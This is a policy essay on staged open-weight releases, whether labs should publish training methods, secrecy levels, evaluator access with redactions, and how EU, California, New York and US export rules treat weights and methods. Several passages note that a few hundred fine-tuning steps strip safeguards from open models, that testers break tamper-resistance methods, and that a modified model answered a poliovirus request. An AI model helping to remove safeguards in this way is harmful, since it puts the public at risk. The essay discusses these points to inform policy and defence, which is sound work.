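Staged release gives testers time to assess a model before its weights are public. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service eleven days before it released the weights, and AISI and CAISI published their assessment in that time. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and through an API, and publishing the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release accomplishes little if the developer has already promised a date for releasing the weights and won't change it.

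Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to give partial access. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own server and let users run the rest. This is slow, because the two parts must communicate for every token, and researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that they work only with its help. This is practical today for models with tens of millions of parameters, but K3 has 2.8 trillion.

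Filtering the training data is one of the few measures that continue to work after release. Casper and colleagues report that it has greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and that one method used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Results vary, and an attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. It is not yet clear whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, and Moonshot's 9.5 points are modest early evidence on this. Filtering is therefore most promising in biology, where the argument that defenders need the same abilities as attackers is weakest.

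A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without material on biological threats answered questions about them well when given a suitable textbook or paper. They do not know how much such a model would lag behind an unfiltered one on complicated real tasks, whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless-looking data, or how well filters work across languages and for larger models.

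Developers have had less success training a finished model to resist tampering. Independent testers have generally broken the best methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Filtered models can withstand thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack that long may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A newer idea is to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the network during training and leave that part out of the release. Amodei calls this research promising, but Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown it to work only at small scale.

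The remaining problems on the list concern tracing models after release. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, and researchers can sometimes infer which model a modified version came from. Better versions of these tools would help investigators identify the model an attacker had used, but only after the attack.

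## The case for and against publishing methods

Evaluators could test Kimi K3 for hacking ability because they had a working model, but they cannot test a training method this way, since its effects depend on who uses it and what they build. People who argue about publishing methods therefore focus more on who will build the next generation of models, how soon, and how carefully than on immediate criminal misuse.

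### Kinds of openness and the race they affect

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* set out many of the arguments in 2017, when leading laboratories still regularly presented their latest work at conferences. It treats openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. Bostrom argues that openness about safety techniques and goals seems good in both the short and the long run. Openness about science and code, and possibly capabilities, probably does good at first by spreading useful techniques, but it could make the final stage of the race to very advanced AI more dangerous.

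If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six more months to make it controllable. It can stop to do that work if its lead is long enough, but in a close race a less careful developer would overtake it. A safety measure that makes a system much slower creates the same problem. Bostrom expects a large enough pool of competitors to contain at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each of n competitors would do so with an independent probability of 10%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three competitors and 65% for ten.

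One advantage of a close race is that it makes it harder for one group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom is less sure who would gain. Open methods make computing power more important, which favours governments and people who are already rich, unless a small group happens to add the last missing idea. Many rival systems would not necessarily keep each other in check either, since those built on the same published design might share the same flaw.

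Leading American laboratories have since stopped publishing most of their methods, but the race is close anyway. AISI and DeepSeek estimate that the best open models are about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. A leader that paused development for six months could lose most or all of its lead.

Publication would probably shorten that lead further. In the earlier example, effective compute at the frontier grew 15-fold a year. If a leader's secret methods triple its efficiency, they add ln 3 ÷ ln 15 of a year, or about five months, to its lead. The leader would lose nearly as much time by publishing them as the safety work in Bostrom's example requires, though competitors would first have to adapt the methods and train new models.

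### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a piece of research makes deliberate misuse more or less likely. They leave out accidents, racing and the general benefits of science.

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Publication helps defenders if it prompts more people to look for a remedy, and if a remedy exists and can spread easily.

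Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

Both sides in the 2019 dispute over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy between AI and computer security is weak, partly because many harmful uses of AI have no equivalent of a software patch. They conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits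 in AI than in software.

Their framework currently leads to different conclusions for different methods. Students could rebuild GPT-2, but only a few organisations could follow a complete recipe for K3, so the Goldilocks zone for a new pre-training method contains well-funded laboratories and states. For a cheap method of fine-tuning public weights, it includes small groups. A developer should therefore be more careful about publishing a cheap way to strip safeguards from open models than a better optimizer such as Muon. Publishing an optimizer doesn't show defenders a specific flaw to fix, but most attackers couldn't use it.

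Developers often argue that someone else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for any single decision and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### The case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for secrecy in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He believes superintelligent AI will decide military competition between states. He argues that a country with a lead of one to two years would have a reasonable margin to make such a system safe, but that with a lead of one to two months, both it and its rival would have to rush.

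Aschenbrenner estimates that American laboratories' unpublished methods could become as valuable as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. By comparison, the chip controls that the United States imposes at great expense might triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, while American laboratories leak methods worth about as much. He argues that methods also need protection earlier than weights, because the laboratories are already discovering the methods that much stronger models will use, while a thief would gain little from GPT-4's weights without the methods.

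At the growth rate used above, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about ten months and a hundredfold advantage about twenty, which is close to the lead Aschenbrenner wants. But if methods improve threefold a year, a developer needs about two years of progress that nobody else copies or rediscovers to gain a tenfold advantage, and about four years to gain a hundredfold one. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, although OpenAI had not published o1's training method.

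Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could protect their secrets, but warned that they would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. Chinese laboratories are now months behind, which could be explained equally well by leaks, independent discovery or distillation.

Secrecy could also keep some dangerous abilities out of reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights might lower the barriers to such abilities. That is a good reason to withhold a few results, but a weak reason to keep every efficiency improvement secret.

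### Slower research and doubtful protection

Brundage agrees that capable states will try to steal AI systems, but suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much. A person can memorise one and pass it on in a sentence or two. It makes more sense to protect weights, because they fill terabytes and hardly anyone needs direct access to them.

The main drawback of secrecy is that it slows research. If a company limits what each employee may know, fewer people look at each problem. Researchers who find the rules unbearable can join a competitor. American companies also cannot simply require security clearances for everyone, because many of their essential staff are not US citizens. Brundage warns that extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect.

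Aschenbrenner replies that the slowdown from secrecy looks unacceptable only because each company considers it alone. A 10% slowdown may hurt one laboratory against its competitors, but if every American laboratory accepts it, the United States keeps its lead over other countries. Quantitative trading firms show that secrecy is possible, since their employees could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation and mostly don't.

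The two positions depend on how fast followers can advance by themselves. If secrecy also slows the leader, its lead grows only if it still advances faster than followers who lack access to its methods. With a slowdown of 10%, followers must advance at less than 90% of the leader's normal speed for the lead to grow. With a slowdown of 50%, which Brundage uses as an example of an untenable slowdown, they must advance at less than half that speed. Aschenbrenner compares keeping an edge of 90% with keeping none, which in effect assumes that followers make no progress by themselves. DeepSeek's attention designs and Moonshot's work on Muon suggest that they can make considerable progress, though nobody has measured how fast.

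A developer can accept all of Brundage's points and still publish nothing. Leaving a method out of a paper takes little effort and keeps it from competitors who would read the paper but would not use espionage. The developer may lose some recruits, because Bostrom points out that researchers like employers who let them publish and build a reputation.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work. Independent researchers found a weakness in Muon after its release, but they could not have corrected an overstated claim about a secret method. Secrecy can also concentrate power if the companies with the most compute keep the best methods to themselves. Publication reduces that concentration only modestly, because those companies would still have more compute. Bostrom warns that wide access could be worse if some future technology, such as an engineered microorganism, is far easier to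 release than to stop.

### What secrecy would require

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a developer would have to do to protect its methods. They define five insight security levels (ISLs), each designed for a stronger adversary than the last. The first protects against amateurs, the third against insiders and organised criminals, and the fifth against a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

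| Level | Main additions | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Security fundamentals and industry best practice, with compartments from ISL2 | Minimal burden |
| ISL3 | Formal data classification, programmes against insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but probably workable in an ordinary company |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated facilities shielded against stray signals, government-standard vetting, divided supply chains, limits on travel and communication | Likely to reshape how the organisation works |

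Each level assumes that the developer already protects its weights to a suitable standard, since a thief could learn some methods from the weights. A developer can protect its weights and its methods at different levels. For example, if it thinks spies mainly want its weights, it might protect them at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

Compartmentalisation means giving people only the information they need for their own work, and it becomes stricter from ISL2 upwards. RAND considers it central because a developer cannot lock a method in one place and can only limit how many devices hold it and how many people know all of it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, if 1,000 people know the secret, and 3% if 30 do.

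Compartmentalizing research protects details better than ideas. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of a breakthrough, but accepts that more must know the basic idea. A competitor that learns only the idea can still skip much of the search, as the academics who built RoseTTAFold did. Publication prevents companies from repeating each other's failed work, but compartments create the same waste within a company, where one team may spend months on an approach that another has already found useless.

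At the top two security levels, researchers might work in closed facilities and need permission to travel or talk to colleagues elsewhere. RAND expects protecting research knowledge to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can guard weights in a few places without interfering with most conversations. Some measures may be impossible without government help, and a developer that might need them later should plan the buildings, vetting and supplier checks years ahead.

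Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a developer would probably need to protect a given insight from a given adversary. They take no position on which insights are worth protecting and leave that judgment to the developer.

### Safety research as the hard case

Many results count as both safety research and capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model follow people's wishes more closely, which is a safety goal, but it also helped turn raw language models into products that people would pay for. This overlap makes it hard to publish safety research while withholding capability research, a rule that would otherwise suit most of the arguments of Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Brundage, who all want AI to be safe.

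A safety result can help attackers more directly. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability, and give the example of a detection system whose published design shows attackers how to avoid detection. A recent case is Moonshot's account of the security material it filtered out of K3.1 Pro's training, which another developer could use to decide what to remove or what to add. Publication seems to have helped defenders more, because careful developers learned roughly how much filtering achieves, while someone who wanted a model to be good at hacking would hardly need Moonshot to suggest training it on hacking.

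Deciding whether to publish a safety result is harder when it also improves capability. Suppose a technique would lower the yearly chance of a serious accident from 4% to 3% at each of five laboratories, but would also bring the next generation of models two months sooner. Publishing it would prevent an expected 0.05 accidents a year, and the developer must compare this with the harm from having two months less to prepare. There is no reliable way to estimate that harm. The developer can at least check whether its competitors already have the part that improves capability. If they do, publishing would do little harm.

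Competition complicates the choice further, because competitors have the least reason to use the safety techniques that are least worrying to publish. These techniques make a model safer but also slower or less capable, whereas developers will readily adopt a safety technique that also makes their models better. Bostrom also raises the possibility that some techniques depend on the details of a particular system. A developer could not fully explain such a technique without revealing part of the system's design.

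Some safety knowledge is easier to share. Brundage wants governments and companies to publish tested designs that let employees use a model without being able to copy its weights. These designs would not make any model more capable. Attackers might learn something about the defences from them, but each company would no longer have to invent its own.

### What Anthropic showed METR and withheld from the public

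Anthropic faced a related problem in 2026 when it let outsiders examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evidence mattered for safety, but much of it described how Anthropic builds models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic gave them internal data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

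Readers can check only part of the evidence for this estimate. One public basis for it is Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. This index gives a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the redacted material was hard even to describe.

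Because of these redactions, outside experts cannot tell whether METR chose the best interpretation of the hidden evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for removing the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz still praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

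The arrangement gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish both corrections without revealing a training method.

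An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), needed no redactions. It assessed the danger of models acting against their developer's wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so they knew less that a competitor could use. Evaluators with deeper access can reach better-founded conclusions but can publish less of the supporting evidence.

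### Publishing the loss curves

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Laboratories had long treated loss curves as among their most sensitive secrets, according to 机器之心. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and that each commit not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply on 4 December.

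The measure is the average surprise of a model at text it has not seen. For N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave each token after reading those before it. Perplexity is e^L when the logarithm is natural. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed dataset from its own codebase. L fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, perplexity first fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14%.

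An overseer and a competitor can both see from the curve that something changed in early 2026. The competitor may take this as a sign that faster progress is possible, but the curve doesn't show how OpenAI achieved it. It also doesn't show how much compute each model took, so neither can tell whether the improvement came from better methods or larger runs.

No one can use the curves to rank the two companies, either. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable. A common test set would allow a ranking, but each developer would have to keep the test text out of its training data, and competitors would learn exactly how far ahead the leader was.

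Loss is also an incomplete basis for a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within an agreed limit and still make its models much more capable. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

### Disclosure for oversight

An overseer needs to know what a model can do, how quickly its developer is advancing, and whether the safeguards work, but rarely how to build the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. The METR assessment shows why the two are hard to separate. Much of the evidence for the strategic claim that "progress has doubled in speed" is technical.

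| Disclosure | What an overseer learns | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | Whether the safeguards match the danger | Which abilities are attainable |
| Loss by date | How fast pre-training is improving | That the same pace is possible |
| Share of compute spent on safety | The developer's priorities | Little |
| Compute used for each model | Whether gains come from methods or scale | How efficient the developer is |
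| Data mixture and training recipe | Where some behaviour comes from | Much of how to build the model |

A developer loses little by making the first three public. Ratios, shares and trends are especially suitable because they let outsiders follow a company over time without learning its absolute figures. But a company can choose a flattering starting date or change what it counts, so someone needs to check the underlying numbers.

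Anthropic gives that job to evaluators. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information, including details of compute and training, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives METR access similar to an employee's and lets it publish its conclusions with the evidence it can share. This covers the last two rows of the table reasonably well, though every evaluator is one more person who could leak a method.

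Anthropic still decided what METR had to leave out. It said the reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers. That is plausible, but a company could use the same power to remove evidence that merely embarrassed it. A second evaluator with no stake in the company could review the redacted material and judge whether each redaction protects a method, without publishing any of it.

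## What existing rules regulate

Anthropic could decide what METR had to leave out because no AI law required or forbade the company to publish its methods. Laws on advanced AI mostly regulate finished models and the companies that build them. Almost none of these laws cover published methods, and some don't cover published weights.

### What sets off a legal duty

| Trigger | Where it appears | Published method | Weights |
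|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act (10²⁵ operations); California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (10²⁶) | Not covered | Covered, whether open or closed |
| Training cost | The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Not covered | Covered |
| Company revenue | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act ($500 million a year) | Not covered | Covered if the model also passes the compute test |
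| Tested capability | EU AI Act; voluntary testing in the United States | Not covered | Covered |
| Release of weights | EU exemption for open models | Not covered | Release removes some duties |
| Transfer of technical information | US export controls | Exempt once public | Exempt once public |

None of these rules imposes extra duties on developers for releasing a model's weights instead of hosting the model. In the EU, releasing the weights of a less powerful model reduces the developer's duties.

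### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models at two levels. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained only to transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

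The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for developers of general-purpose models: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to companies that build on the model, having a policy for complying with copyright law, and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* adds that those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there.

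To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture and how to use the model. The licence must let people use, modify and share it. These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the developer can withhold its training code. But BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* notes that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, and that charging for technical support can count as making money from the model. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify either, since some large companies need Moonshot's agreement before using K3 commercially.

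The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The law still presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 2026. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, whether or not the weights are public, although protecting weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them. Developers can contest the presumption by arguing that their model lacks high impact capabilities, as described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

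Several open models are close to the threshold. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, counting both the original 15 trillion tokens and the 2 trillion that Xu and colleagues added. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ before post-training. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that developers may estimate their compute from chip use or the model's design, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size could put the estimate for V4-Pro on either side of the threshold.

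Someone who modifies a model becomes a regulated provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. When the original figure is unavailable and the model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. DeepSeek used almost exactly that much compute to train the whole of V3. Fine-tuning a model for a few hundred steps to remove its safeguards takes far less, so these duties don't apply to the modification that most worries opponents of open release.

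Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that companies never release publicly. Its duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For an open model, restricting access would mostly mean keeping it out of European products.

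### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer of such a model must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a basic report on the model when making it available. A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish, and follow, a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

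SB 53 treats models the same whether developers release them for download or offer them as a hosted service. The framework the law requires must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, but the developer may still release them. The developer can also keep its methods secret, because the law lets it remove trade secrets from what it publishes.

The revenue test exempts small companies from paperwork they could hardly afford, but it is a poor guide to danger because a start-up can raise billions from investors before it has a product or any revenue.

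The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models distilled from these if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to train. Most of its duties fell on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training covered models. The bill calculated cost as the price of renting the compute for the final training run at average US cloud rates, so spending on experiments did not count.

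Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. The amendments based it on California's definitions, which contain no cost or distillation test, and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident under the New York act, compared with 15 days under California's law.

A distillation test would have been hard to enforce because the state would have had to show where a developer's training data came from. Developers can also train on another model's answers unintentionally, since ordinary web pages can contain them.

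### How export controls treat publication

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations can apply to research knowledge because they control certain technical information as well as goods and software. Explaining controlled information to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even in an American office.

But the regulations don't apply to information that is publicly available without restrictions on passing it on, or to the results of research intended for publication. A company might need a licence to send an unpublished training recipe to one blacklisted Chinese firm, but not to post it online for everyone. Most AI training methods also aren't on the list of controlled technologies, so a licence is usually needed only when the recipient, its country or the intended use is restricted.

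Exempting published work makes some sense, because the government can't control who reads it. But the exemption also lets a developer avoid the control by sharing more widely. According to an article in Just Security, the rules were designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. A hosted model can produce new technical information on request for anonymous users anywhere, and some of that information may be controlled.

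The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 created an export control specifically for model weights. It would have required licences to export weights to many destinations if the model was closed and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, since anyone could already get a more powerful model.

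On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it and began to rescind it. Even if the rule had remained in place, its new control would not have covered methods.

### The June action and voluntary testing

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for all customers.

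According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the dispute began when the White House flagged a security vulnerability whose seriousness Anthropic questioned. The models were offline for nearly three weeks. Letting someone query a hosted model may not be an export, because the weights never leave the developer's machines.

The order worked only because both models were hosted, and it did not restrict similar abilities elsewhere. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

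Testing before release is officially voluntary under federal policy. An executive order in June called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Another Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), argues that the export action and the government's informal requests have created a licensing system in practice. Developers have a strong reason to agree to testing when they know that Commerce can shut down their products.

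Early access is most useful for open weights, because the government can still ask for changes before copies exist. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects the objection that such a review is pointless for open models because users can strip out the safeguards afterwards. It describes one case in which a modified Chinese model answered a request for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic, but points out that closed models can lose their safeguards too, for example through fine-tuning. That justifies reviewing both kinds of model, although the host of a closed model can still refuse a fine-tuning job.

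### Whether a ban on Chinese models could work

K3's release in July intensified debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. By mid-October, the administration had not added the companies it accused of distillation.

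Listing Moonshot would restrict exports to the company, but it would not ban K3, because an American who downloads the model is receiving something from Moonshot, not exporting to it. A ban would need other powers, such as those Commerce used in 2024 to prohibit sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's customers depended on regular updates, which the government could cut off, whereas K3's users need nothing more from Moonshot once they have the weights.

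*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Large cloud companies are one plausible chokepoint, since few people can run a model of K3's size themselves. Procurement rules and orders to cloud companies could keep K3 out of most American products, but would do much less to stop a criminal group that already has a copy and rents chips abroad.

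A ban would also have to define which models count as Chinese. Cursor built an American product partly on a Kimi model, and a third company could train a new model on that product's answers. A narrow definition would be easy to evade, while a broad one could cover companies that don't know where their model came from.

The Lawfare article that reports GLM-5.2's release calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. It cites the fact that the gap with China narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gap might have narrowed further without the controls. It's more relevant that chip controls can stop a physical shipment, whereas a ban on a published model tries to stop people from copying a file.

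The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, warns that an American ban would also hurt startups and scientists who regularly use open models, and it would rather "regulate conduct, not code". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, worries that other countries will come to depend on paid Chinese services built around the free weights. A ban inside the United States would not reduce that dependence.

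China could restrict its developers more effectively than the United States could, because it can stop a release before anyone has a copy. Uren reports that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If it adopted them, American users would lose access to future Chinese models even without an American ban.

Licensing also raises a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but says any licensing system should include free-speech protections. The case for protecting research papers is much stronger. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that licensing the export of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. A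 licence requirement for papers on training methods would meet at least as much resistance.

### One model under each rule

Suppose a Californian start-up with $40 million in annual revenue trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Post-training brings the total to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which cost about $45 million at the prices used earlier for a 2026 run. The start-up takes its methods from published papers and buys 100 billion tokens of answers from a closed frontier model, the teacher. It then releases the model's weights worldwide under Apache 2.0.

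| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with the systemic-risk duties | Compute is twice the 10²⁵ threshold, so the open-model exemption ends |
| SB 53 | No | Compute is below 10²⁶ |
| RAISE Act, 2025 bill | To the model, perhaps, but few duties for the developer | Distillation costing over $5 million, but total spending below $100 million |
| RAISE Act, using California's definitions | No | Compute is below 10²⁶ |
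| Diffusion rule, if it had survived | No | Compute is below 10²⁶, and the weights are public |
| Current US export controls | No, after publication | Published methods and weights are exempt |
| US testing before release | Only if the start-up agrees | The framework is voluntary |

New York's distillation clause would have applied only if the teacher model itself passed both the 10²⁶ compute test and the $100 million test. Kaplan disclosed that most 2026 Claude models took less compute than 10²⁶, so a dataset from an ordinary Claude release would not have triggered the clause. Even with a larger teacher, the start-up would have passed the $100 million total only with its third model of this size.

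The result under the EU rule depends slightly on how the start-up counts the teacher's work. If the teacher has 500 billion active parameters, generating the answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10²³ in all, which adds 0.5% to the student's total. Counting the teacher's training as well could put the student above 10²⁶ operations, but Article 51 refers to computation used for the model's own training, which better fits counting only the generation of the answers.

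EU rules would also require the start-up to publish a summary of its training data. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a developer must disclose any use of synthetic data from other models and name those models. The rule does not prohibit distillation, but the summary could give the teacher's owner evidence of it.

None of these rules would stop the start-up from publishing its complete recipe. A competitor could follow it to build a similar model, and regulators would have no reason to get involved until that model existed.

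### What falling compute needs do to a threshold

If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, the start-up could match its own model a year later with 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A sixfold cut would lower that to 3.3 × 10²⁴. Both figures are below the EU threshold, so the later model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk and could qualify for the open-model exemption, even though it would be as capable as the first.

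An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about two years at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. Each useful method that developers publish speeds this up for everyone, so the effect of rules that don't cover methods still depends on what developers share.

The largest models have also been using more compute, which causes the opposite problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario for 2030 and 528 in its aggressive one. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the count for 2026 may be too high, at least for Anthropic. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional while missing small ones that have become dangerous. Raising it would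 exclude more of the unexceptional models but also miss more of the dangerous ones.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms or hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. California's law requires a state agency to review the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

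Rules still use compute as a trigger because developers can estimate it before training ends and its definition leaves them relatively little to dispute. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but is a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe.

### Why a cost threshold needs an exact definition

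The start-up's final run cost $45 million. If it spent 4 to 10 times that on development compute in total, the range found for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, the total would be $180 million to $450 million. A $100 million threshold would therefore exclude the start-up if it counted only the final run, but include it if it counted all development compute.

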